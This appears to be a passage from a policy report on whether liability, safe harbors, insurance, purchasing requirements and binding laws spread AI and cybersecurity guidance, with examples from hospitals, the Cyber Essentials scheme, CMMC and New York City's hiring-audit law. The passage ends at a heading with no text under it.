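Suppose a hospital uses AI software that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration and alerts a nurse if the score gets too high. The vendor advertises that the software catches 80% of patients who deteriorate. One night a man recovering from surgery develops an infection, but his score stays low. Nobody checks on him for four hours, he suffers brain damage, and his family sues the hospital.

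If the hospital never tested the software on its own patients, the family's expert can cite the Joint Commission's guidance and point out that most hospitals with predictive AI report testing most of their models. The family still has to show that the missing test made a difference. If the software misses one patient in five, as advertised, a test would have found nothing wrong.

Now suppose the hospital had tested the software on 300 past patients who deteriorated and found that it caught 234 of them (78%). The hospital had also told its nurses that a low score doesn't mean a patient is safe, and had kept its routine checks every four hours. It could then show the jury that it knew the software would miss some patients and had a plan for them. The family could argue that four hours was too long between checks, but that case would be harder to win.

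If the software had caught only 165 of the 300 (55%) in the same test, and the AI committee had written "revisit next quarter" in its minutes with no sign that anyone did, the family's lawyer could use those records to prove that the hospital knew about the problem.

An AI policy that a hospital doesn't follow can also leave it worse off than having no policy. If the policy promises a test every six months and nobody has done one, a family suing the hospital can use the policy as evidence of what the hospital itself thought reasonable. Breaking its own rule doesn't automatically make the hospital negligent, since it may have set itself a higher standard than the law does.

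We can use invented numbers to illustrate when testing is worth the legal risk. Suppose the family has a 40% chance of winning if the hospital never tested, 20% if it tested and dealt with whatever it found, and 70% if it found a serious problem and ignored it. Let *r* be the chance that a hospital that tests finds a serious problem and ignores it.

Chance of losing after testing = 0.20 × (1 − *r*) + 0.70 × *r* = 0.20 + 0.50*r*

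This is below 40% as long as *r* is below 0.4. Testing therefore lowers the legal risk for a hospital that usually acts on bad results and raises it for one that seldom does. The calculation leaves out the best reason to test, which is that fixing a bad model reduces patient injuries and therefore lawsuits.

### Malpractice law does change what doctors do

Some American states used to judge doctors by the customs of local doctors and later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) compared how often doctors used various treatments and tests before and after the switch. The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. In a state where doctors performed an operation on 20 patients per 1,000, against 30 nationally, the rate would rise to between 23 and 25. *Do Physicians Respond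 to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found that surgery rates converged in a similar way, and more strongly in rural counties.

This is good evidence that the standard of care affects practice, including in places that are often hard to reach with guidance. But the doctors were moving toward what other doctors did, which could be better or worse than their earlier practice and might not match any published advice.

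A newer study by Mushinski and Zahran looks at guidance directly. It uses birth records from 1990 to 2002, when the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists changed its advice on vaginal birth after a previous cesarean, the practice the Ontario trial tried to encourage. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026), doctors in states where the law applies a national standard were less likely to adopt an innovation before it became normal practice nationally, and more likely to adopt it afterwards.

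If AI follows this pattern, liability will do little to spread a new recommendation that few hospitals have adopted, and may discourage its use. It will put more pressure on the last hospitals to adopt a practice that most others already follow. Testing models for accuracy may be reaching that stage, at least among hospitals in larger systems.

Liability can also work against guidance for a long time. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health and the college both encouraged hospitals to let more women try for a vaginal birth after a cesarean, but a later survey found that 44% of California hospitals still did not allow it. Worry about malpractice was one reason doctors had turned away from these births in the 1990s, though probably not the main reason everywhere. *Relationship Between Malpractice Litigation Pressure and Rates of Cesarean Section* (2009) found that legal pressure influences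 how doctors deliver babies, but the effects "are not large." States that capped damages for pain and suffering, or that screened claims before trial, had somewhat fewer cesareans.

### The anesthesia standards

The best-known case of liability helping to spread professional standards began at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. The hospitals' malpractice insurer pushed for a solution, and in 1985 a committee wrote standards for monitoring patients during surgery. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national version in October 1986. The first rule required a qualified person to stay in the room for the whole anesthetic, which had not always happened.

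Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, writes that the American Society of Anesthesiologists called its monitoring rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines so that a doctor who willfully ignored them would be sure to lose a malpractice case. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee, so he is not a neutral source, and a patient would still have had to prove that the lapse caused the injury. But the wording clearly increased the legal risk of ignoring the rules.

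Insurers also gave anesthesiologists a financial incentive. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists discounts of 20% to 25% in several states for those who followed the standards or used both a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In Massachusetts, a 20% discount on the 1990 premium of $17,219 saved a doctor about $3,400 a year.

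Islam and Auerbach found in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that virtually all American anesthesiologists came to follow the standards, though no regulation required it. It is less clear how much of this change was due to fear of liability. Eichhorn says that a majority of anesthesiologists were already following most of the practices in the standards. Claims at one Colorado insurer fell after it issued guidelines, though it neither required nor rewarded compliance.

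The evidence on outcomes is weaker still. Islam and Auerbach describe a review of more than a million operations at the Harvard hospitals, which found 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia. Only one happened after the hospitals adopted their standards, but with so few accidents the difference was not statistically significant. A randomized trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no difference in deaths or complications. Eichhorn regards falling premiums as a form of proof, and reports that Harvard's fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. But premiums were also falling for other doctors in some places, and in Massachusetts insurers expected a cut of 20% to 25% for all physicians in 1991.

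The standards had advantages that most AI guidance lacks. A hospital could buy an oximeter, and a doctor could tick a box to record its use. The society also waited until the equipment was common before requiring it, only "encouraging" pulse oximetry in 1986 and making it mandatory in 1989. An insurer can't check a hospital's evaluation of a sepsis model nearly as easily, and it has few past claims to use in estimating how much a good evaluation should save.

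The success also seems to have made the society more cautious. Eichhorn thinks the society is highly unlikely to create any more detailed standards of care, partly because of the legal consequences. It now publishes "practice parameters" instead, though some anesthesiologists complain that patients' lawyers treat these as standards. Fear of liability can affect those who write guidance as well as those who read it. A professional body that worries about its members being sued has a reason to keep its advice on AI vague.

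### Maine's unused defense

A 1990 Maine law let doctors in four specialties defend themselves in a malpractice case by showing that they had followed one of about 19 state-approved guidelines. A patient's lawyer could not use a guideline against a doctor who had not raised it first. One guideline covered when emergency doctors could safely skip neck X-rays after a car accident. Many doctors had been ordering them for almost everyone because they feared lawsuits.

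*Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reports that between 90% and 97% of eligible doctors enrolled in the program, depending on their specialty. But no doctor used the defense in court during the eight years the guidelines were in force, and the state let the program expire.

The guidelines covered very little of what doctors get sued for, perhaps 1% or 2% of cases by one organizer's estimate. Defense lawyers also preferred to present a doctor to the jury as a thoughtful professional rather than someone working through a checklist, and they worried that the guidelines would be used against their clients despite what the law said.

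A defense that nobody uses in court could still change practice if it made doctors feel safer. In *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), the GAO, which investigates for Congress, said it had too little data to tell whether this had happened. The main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems. Maine is therefore poor evidence that legal protection fails to change practice, but it shows that nearly everyone can sign up for a program without anyone knowing whether the participants work differently.

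### Safe harbors for data security and AI

A safe harbor protects an organization from liability, wholly or partly, if it follows a named standard. Ohio's 2018 data protection law, which appears in the Ohio Revised Code as *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, is the model for several others. A business that suffers a data breach can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one NIST wrote as voluntary advice.

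The law requires the business to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program, so a written policy that the business doesn't follow isn't enough. What counts as an adequate program depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, its resources and the cost of security tools, so a four-person firm doesn't need the same program as a bank. When a framework changes, the business has a year to comply with the new version.

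Proving conformity with a framework may be expensive. The law firm Vorys notes in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the frameworks have no standard certification, so a business may have trouble showing that it conformed. By October 2025 six states had laws of this general kind, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). The number of states does not show how many businesses improved their security to qualify.

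Texas has applied the idea to AI, but narrowly. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans things like using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. An organization can't be held liable for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to the AI RMF) or another recognized framework. It is also protected if it finds the violation through testing, even if it follows no framework.

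This protection has limited value. Few schools, clinics or small firms set out to do what the act forbids, though a clinic could break the act's rule that patients must be told when AI is used in their care. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and organizations have 60 days to fix a problem before facing a penalty. The safe harbor also doesn't protect a hospital from a negligence suit, which is what the family in the hospital example would bring.

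### Colorado drops its reward for following NIST

Colorado's 2024 AI act required organizations that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or medical care, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. They could show this by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act also offered a defense against enforcement. To use it under the bill as introduced, an organization had to follow a recognized risk framework and have measures to find and correct violations (Colorado General Assembly, *SB24-205*, 2024).

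Some of the act's requirements did not apply to deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the conditions for this exemption included that the firm did not train the AI on its own data and that it gave consumers access to an impact assessment of the system. A small firm using ordinary hiring software might have qualified if its vendor supplied the assessment.

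The act never took effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Industry had lobbied hard against it, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had sued. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which starts on January 1, 2027.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the NIST defense, the exemption for small deployers and the duty to run a risk management program. Deployers must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, offer a human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. Complying with the act is not a defense to a claim under any other law. Hospitals in the state are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions,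 and schools can use their existing procedures for student records.

Organizations that had begun following the NIST framework to prepare for the 2024 act lost the legal reward for doing so before they could use it. Goodwin nevertheless expects the new law to encourage testing, because developers and deployers will both want evidence that they were careful. In discrimination cases, the law divides fault between them and bars contracts that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. The reasoning is sound, but Goodwin sells advice on AI compliance, and nobody can test its prediction until the law takes effect. The incentive is also much less visible to a small business than a specific reward for following a named framework.

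### Do lawyers tell their clients not to test?

The hospital example suggests that a cautious lawyer might advise a client to write less down. Texas's act gives organizations another reason to do so, and to measure less, because they would have less to hand over if the attorney general investigated a complaint. In an investigation, the office can ask for any metrics the organization uses to judge its AI system and for the system's known limitations.

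The advice that law firms publish mostly favors creating records rather than avoiding them. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine tells deployers to keep records that demonstrate compliance, review their vendor contracts and set up human review. Goodwin suggests that some deployers may find a risk assessment necessary even though the new law no longer requires one. But the Colorado law requires deployers to keep records, so this advice is weak evidence about voluntary testing, and a lawyer who thinks a client should avoid creating a damaging document is unlikely to say so on a public website. The resistance of Maine's defense lawyers to guidelines written to protect their own clients is better evidence that the worry is real.

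Hospitals have some protection from this problem. Most states keep certain internal reviews of medical care out of court, and a federal law protects safety information that hospitals share with approved patient safety organizations. These protections were designed for reviews of medical errors, and whether they cover a routine test of an AI model may depend on who ran the test and why. A small firm has no comparable protection unless it involves a lawyer from the start, which costs more than the test.

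### What insurers can add

Insurers can reward precautions when they know which ones prevent claims, as the anesthesia discounts show. With AI, some have started by limiting what they cover. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies.

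An insurance exclusion is a poor way to spread guidance, because a firm that tests its chatbot carefully loses the same cover as one that doesn't. It might persuade some firms to use less AI. A discount or a condition of coverage would reward the careful firm, but only if the insurer asks the right question. If the insurer asks whether a firm has an AI policy, more firms will write one. A question about who checks the chatbot's answers, and how often, is harder to answer with a template, and a firm that answers falsely could lose its cover when it makes a claim.

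Small firms are the most exposed to the new clauses, since general liability insurance is often the main policy they buy and few owners read the wording at renewal. Hospitals usually insure against malpractice separately, and a clause about generative AI wouldn't apply to a predictive risk score. Many school districts get their insurance from pools they run jointly with other districts. A pool can set its own terms and already advises its members on safety, so it could promote AI guidance to hundreds of districts.

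### Where the fear is strong enough to matter

Fear of liability is most likely to spread guidance in hospitals, rather than in schools or small firms. Hospitals are sued often, their insurers follow the claims closely, and patients' lawyers can find experts to explain what other hospitals do. The pressure should be strongest for practices that are already common and easy to document, such as telling nurses about a model's limits. It should be weaker for thorough local evaluation, which is less common among independent hospitals and can produce unfavorable results. A large hospital system with analysts can fix the problems it finds, but a rural hospital that can't may avoid testing for fear of having a bad result on file.

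Public schools have much less reason to fear liability. Many states give school districts immunity from at least some negligence claims, often including claims over officials' policy choices, though the details vary a lot. Courts have also generally refused to hear claims of "educational malpractice." In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California appeals court rejected a claim by a graduate who could barely read, partly because it saw no workable standard of care for teaching. A student who learns less because of a bad AI tutor would face the same obstacle. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue under the main federal student privacy law, so parents can't use it to sue if a teacher pastes their child's name into a chatbot.

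Governmental immunity usually doesn't block federal discrimination claims, so a district has more reason to worry about software that flags disabled students unfairly than about a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Private schools generally lack it, so negligence claims are a bigger threat to them.

Small firms can be sued, but those with little money and no insurance for the claim are poor targets. The main federal law against job discrimination doesn't apply to employers with fewer than 15 workers, though many state laws do. A safe harbor won't lead an owner to follow the NIST framework unless the owner has heard of the framework and thinks a lawsuit is likely enough to justify the work. Liability will probably affect most of these firms indirectly, through an insurer's renewal form or a software vendor worried about being sued.

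## Can purchasing carry guidance to organizations that would ignore it?

Purchasing can carry guidance to organizations that would otherwise ignore it, but it works best on firms with large customers. A big buyer can require its suppliers to follow guidance as a condition of their contracts. A supplier can also build guidance into a product, so that thousands of small customers follow it without reading it. The best measurements come from Cyber Essentials, a British cybersecurity certificate. They show that many firms got certified because customers demanded it, but it is less clear how many became more secure as a result.

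### Why a contract gets attention

Under a contract requirement, a small firm needs someone's approval in advance, which it seldom needs under guidance alone. The need for advance approval was the strongest of the four pressures Parrillo found.

Suppose a 15-person cleaning company makes £3,000 a year from a contract with its local council. Ignoring official security guidance costs the company almost nothing on average, since no inspector is likely to visit. But if the council renews only with suppliers that hold a certificate costing a few hundred pounds, the company would lose £3,000 a year by ignoring the guidance. The owner doesn't need to have heard of the guidance, because the council will explain what it wants.

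Following guidance takes even less effort from the owner when it is built into a product. If a firm's email service requires a second login step after the password, everyone in the firm follows that piece of security advice whether or not they know it exists.

### Who holds the certificate

Cyber Essentials, a scheme owned by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who has access, and protection against malware. The scheme launched in June 2014, and certain government contracts involving sensitive or personal information soon required it, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*. For most other firms it is voluntary. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire about itself and an assessor reviews it. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical test. Both certificates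 last a year.

The government publishes quarterly counts of certificates in its *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024). CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) divides those counts by the number of British businesses with employees.

| Employees | Certificates as a share of businesses, year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 10–49 | 5.2% | 7.4% |
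| 50–249 | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | 40.4% | 51.6% |

The overall figure for 2026 is 3.3%. All these percentages are probably too high, because one organization can hold several certificates and because some certificates belong to charities and public bodies, which the count of businesses excludes.

In DSIT's survey of businesses, 35% of large ones said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, well below the 52% in the table. Businesses holding more than one certificate may explain much of that gap. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 12% said they adhered, which is higher than the table's figure, perhaps because some firms use the controls without having a certificate.

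Certification is growing fastest, in percentage terms, among the smallest firms. If the share of them that is certified keeps rising by about a fifth each year, it will still take roughly a decade to reach one in ten.

The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which Ipsos ran for DSIT, covers businesses with at least 50 employees and charities with incomes above £1 million. The share of businesses saying they adhered to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of businesses saying they didn't know which security standards they followed fell from 20% to 11%, so part of the rise may come from respondents knowing more about the standards their businesses already followed.

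Interviews with the same organizations at two points in time are compatible with the rise, even though they show a 13% gain in adherence and a 39% loss. The two percentages must have different bases, because far fewer than 39% of organizations adhered in the first place. If 20 out of 100 organizations adhere at first, losing 39% of them removes about eight, while gaining 13% of the other 80 adds about ten, so total adherence rises slightly. Some of the organizations counted as losses had also moved to another standard. The certificate records suggest more stability, with about 85% to 90% of certificates renewed each year.

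### How much of this is due to customers

In late 2023, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held the certificate. Asked for the main reason they first got it, 35% named a contract requirement, 17% named a customer requirement, and 16% said they wanted to improve their own security. On average, a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate. One owner of a very small business said the government's approach of "asking nicely" was not working.

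The sample was not random. Much of the recruitment went through the companies that issue the certificates, and firms that found certification useful may have been more willing to respond.

The share was lower in application records for the year to June 2026, where about 29% of certificates followed a requirement from a customer, regulator, insurer or funder. Another 40% of applicants said they wanted to give their customers confidence. CyberSmart classes that as a voluntary reason but acknowledges that customers may have expected a certificate without writing it into a contract. The records also include renewals, whereas Pye Tait asked why organizations first applied.

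Private buyers now matter at least as much as the government. Commercial contracts were the stated reason for 5,736 certificates that year, compared with 5,291 for government contracts. In DSIT's latest survey, 26% of large businesses required their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, up from 10% a year earlier. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. Among businesses of all sizes, 3% required it.

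The government is trying to extend this practice. In May 2026, it invited firms to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (DSIT, 2026). Signatories promise to check which of their suppliers are certified and to require the certificate where the risk justifies it. If the pledge works, certification should rise among suppliers with fewer than 50 employees. It can't do much to raise certification among cafés or hairdressers, because their customers are members of the public, who won't ask for a certificate.

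### Are certified firms more secure?

A firm that gets a certificate to win a contract may already have had the controls it requires. Most of the organizations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. If they are right, the contract requirement mainly produced paperwork. The evaluators suspect these organizations were overconfident, since some users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. But interviewees also complained that the scheme was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

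Firms can also have the controls without the certificate. Roughly five times as many British businesses report having all five controls as report adhering to the scheme.

The controls seem to work. According to Pye Tait, Such and colleagues found in 2015 that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. That result applies to properly installed controls, and a questionnaire can't guarantee proper installation.

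Evidence on actual attacks is weaker. Insured organizations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than those with the same policy but no certificate, but organizations that choose certification are probably more careful in other ways too. The NCSC also promotes St. James's Place, a wealth management company that required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. This is closer to a test of purchasing, because the partners did not all volunteer. However, it is one company's before-and-after figure with no comparison group, and the NCSC, which owns the scheme, chose to publicize it.

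Most users can't tell whether demanding the certificate from suppliers has helped. In Pye Tait's survey, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

### When nobody checks the contract

The US Defense Department has tried a tougher version of the same idea. NIST, which also wrote the AI RMF, publishes a security standard for sensitive but unclassified government information. The standard doesn't bind companies by itself, but the department made it binding on many suppliers by writing it into their contracts. For years, the department largely relied on suppliers to say whether they complied.

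Defense contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate only nine. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) reports deficiencies at the nine, including failures to use multifactor authentication (a second login step), enforce strong passwords and fix known vulnerabilities. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defense agencies had no process for checking whether companies used the required controls.

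Nine contractors are too few to show how common each problem was. But the audit does show that even when a requirement is legally binding, contractors may comply only on paper if the buyer never checks.

A later case shows that a company's assessment of itself can be very wrong. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 in 2021 under the Defense Department's scoring system, which runs from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, a consultant the company hired put the score at −142 the next year, but the company left the old score in place until 2023. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

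The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was to replace many self-assessments with outside assessments. The outside assessments were due to become mandatory for many contractors on November 10, 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). In July, four months before that date, the department suspended the requirement and kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

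One problem was a shortage of outside assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were only around 100, while experts thought the program needed thousands. The department had estimated in 2024 that more than 76,000 companies would need an outside assessment, which works out to about 760 for each assessor.

Cost was the other problem, especially for small suppliers. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors who would have had to pay. For now the department is relying on self-assessments and some evaluations of its own. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)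 reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program in October.

The threat of a requirement may have changed some behavior anyway. In a survey by the assessment company Redspin, most respondents were still working toward certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey may overstate this, because Redspin sells these assessments and companies that had given up on certification had less reason to respond. Still, a contractor that has spent a year preparing might reasonably finish, particularly if it expects the requirement to return.

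Cyber Essentials and CMMC show a trade-off between the cost of checking suppliers and the reliability of the result. A small supplier can afford to complete a questionnaire, but the result relies heavily on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. An outside assessment is more trustworthy, but it costs more and there may not be enough assessors to do it. The trade-off is worse for AI because careful use of a chatbot is harder to inspect than a firewall.

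### Building guidance into the product

Many buyers leave security to the seller. In DSIT's survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies, and another 12% did not consider it at all. Only 22% of businesses overall considered it to a large extent, compared with 69% of large businesses. A vendor's default settings could therefore affect far more small firms than a government guide does.

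The share of the smallest firms requiring two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year, while the share of all businesses training staff in security stayed at 19%. This fits the idea that the advice reaches firms through the software they buy. Microsoft, for instance, has turned on extra login protection by default for new business accounts since 2019. However, the survey didn't record why firms adopted two-factor authentication, and the IT companies that many of them hire may be partly responsible.

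Vendors can also spread bad practice. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer-management software didn't support multifactor authentication. The business had pointed this out during installation but adopted the software anyway.

For AI, the tutoring experiment with guardrails is some evidence that the product matters. The differences between hospitals with different records vendors are also evidence of this, though less clear.

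Some AI guidance is easier to build into software than the rest. A vendor can stop a school chatbot from keeping conversations, or have it warn a teacher who pastes in a list of names. The vendor can also add a button that says "I have checked this," but can't make the teacher read the text before pressing it.

### Purchasing rules for AI

The US government has begun using its purchasing to set terms for AI vendors. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. In it, the Office directed federal agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and to avoid depending on one vendor. A second memorandum, in December 2025, required contract terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models.

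These memoranda bind federal agencies, so they affect a school or a small firm only if vendors offer everyone the same terms. A vendor may well do so when a separate government version would be expensive to maintain. But it can easily promise not to train on federal data while continuing to train on a dentist's. There is little public evidence so far on whether the memoranda have changed the products that other customers get.

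Local governments have tried to gain bargaining power by sharing documents. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, now includes hundreds of public agencies. Its templates include an AI policy, a vendor agreement and a "FactSheet" on which the vendor describes how its system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. A small town can ask the same questions as a large city without hiring an AI specialist, and a vendor can complete one form instead of a different one for each agency. The coalition's membership shows that agencies want this help, but not how many of them have rejected a product, or obtained a better one, because of what a FactSheet revealed.

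School districts have gone further with student data by sharing contract terms. The Student Data Privacy Consortium publishes a standard national agreement that limits what a vendor may do with students' information. A vendor that has signed it with one district can offer the same terms to others in the state, which accept them by signing a single page. A district with 900 students can then get terms that a much larger one negotiated. This is probably the best existing model for small buyers of AI, though it covers privacy, not whether a tutoring tool teaches well.

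The agreements have been shown to spread contract terms, but that doesn't necessarily protect data. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen login to take student and teacher records from PowerSchool, whose software thousands of districts use. Many of those districts had privacy agreements with the company. An agreement lets a district hold the vendor responsible after a breach, but the district still depends on security it can't inspect. Relying on vendors' products to put guidance into practice also concentrates risk, because one vendor's mistake can affect all its customers at once.

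### AI that nobody buys

Purchasing rules only affect AI that goes through formal purchasing, and a lot of AI reaches organizations in other ways. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquire AI without a conventional competitive purchase, for example because the tool is free or costs too little to trigger a review. Nineteen interviews can't show what share of AI arrives this way, but they show that even careful purchasing rules can miss some of the tools a city's staff use.

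Teachers and small-firm employees can sign up for a free chatbot in a minute. No purchasing officer sees the sign-up, and the user accepts the vendor's standard terms. A district can block the site on its own network, but not on a teacher's phone.

AI features are harder to catch through purchasing when vendors add them to software an organization already uses. For example, a school might have reviewed its word processor in 2021, before an update added a writing assistant. If the contract isn't up for renewal until 2028, the school has no purchasing decision before then that would prompt it to ask about the new feature. Even the federal memorandum of April 2025 leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. That exemption saves agencies from reviewing every spell-checker, but it covers more uses of AI as vendors add AI features to ordinary office software.

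Small buyers also have little influence over the products they do buy. A five-person accounting firm can't negotiate with Microsoft or Google, so it can realistically choose only whether to use the product. Shared templates help much more when several vendors compete for the same customers than when one company supplies the software that everything else in the office depends on.

Buyers who can ask questions usually have to trust the answers. A FactSheet is a vendor's account of its own product, and the defense contractors' experience is a good reason to be wary of such accounts. A vendor can mislead without lying by reporting the test on which its model did best, or an average that hides poor results for some groups. Buyers can reduce the problem by asking for the test data and writing the answers into the contract, so that a false answer has consequences.

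Even an honest vendor can't do all of a buyer's testing. A reading tutor tested on native English speakers may work badly for other children, just as the sepsis models did worse in new hospitals. A contract can require the vendor to help with local evaluation, such as by supplying software that compares a model's predictions with the outcomes of a hospital's own patients. The hospital still needs someone to review the results and the authority to switch the model off.

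## Do binding rules work better in the same sectors?

Binding rules probably produce more written policies than guidance does, but there is little evidence so far that they change daily work more. The clearest examples for AI are a New York City law on hiring software, state laws requiring school districts to adopt AI policies, and a European duty to train staff. All of them gave organizations enough discretion to do very little.

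### A law as someone would really enforce it

Guidance as people actually follow it should be compared with a law as people would actually follow it, because a legislature can't guarantee perfect obedience. The law would come with exemptions, a complaints line and a limited number of inspectors. Federal workplace safety rules, for example, are binding, but most employers rarely see an inspector.

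Making a rule binding mostly raises *q*, the chance that an organization loses a case, and *s*, the penalty if it does. Neither increase adds much to the expected cost of enforcement if *p*, the chance that anyone opens a case, is close to zero.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions have had to hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

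The auditor compares how often the software favors people of each sex and race:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though other discrimination laws still apply.

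The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up email to the employers turned up 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study reveals little about small firms.

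### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore buy the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to disclose its decision.

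Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may use no such software, for example, or may have concluded that its software isn't covered. It may never have heard of the law, or may have done the audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Only some of these reasons involve a violation, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. The researchers call this situation "null compliance."

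The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered, which is unknown. It would be 70% if the law covered only 20, including the 14 with audits, and 7% if it covered 200.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Someone checking that employer's website could not tell this change from ignoring the law.

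*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits up to November 2024, more than the earlier search, but ran into the same problem. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one of these audits, whereas more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software includes automated screening, but nobody knows how much of it the law covers.

### What the audits show about bias

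Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Most of the software may treat groups about equally, or employers with bad results may not have published them. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio as evidence, and no federal rule protects an employer that published it to comply with a city law. A hospital deciding whether to record a poor test result faces the same problem, except that New York's employers must publish theirs on a website.

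Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants, none of whom advanced, did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, then 45 of 140 women advanced, and the ratio falls to 0.64. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data like this, they found that many tools could fall below 0.8. A Stanford study also found that hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Full compliance with the law would therefore not guarantee fairer hiring.

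### How the city enforced it

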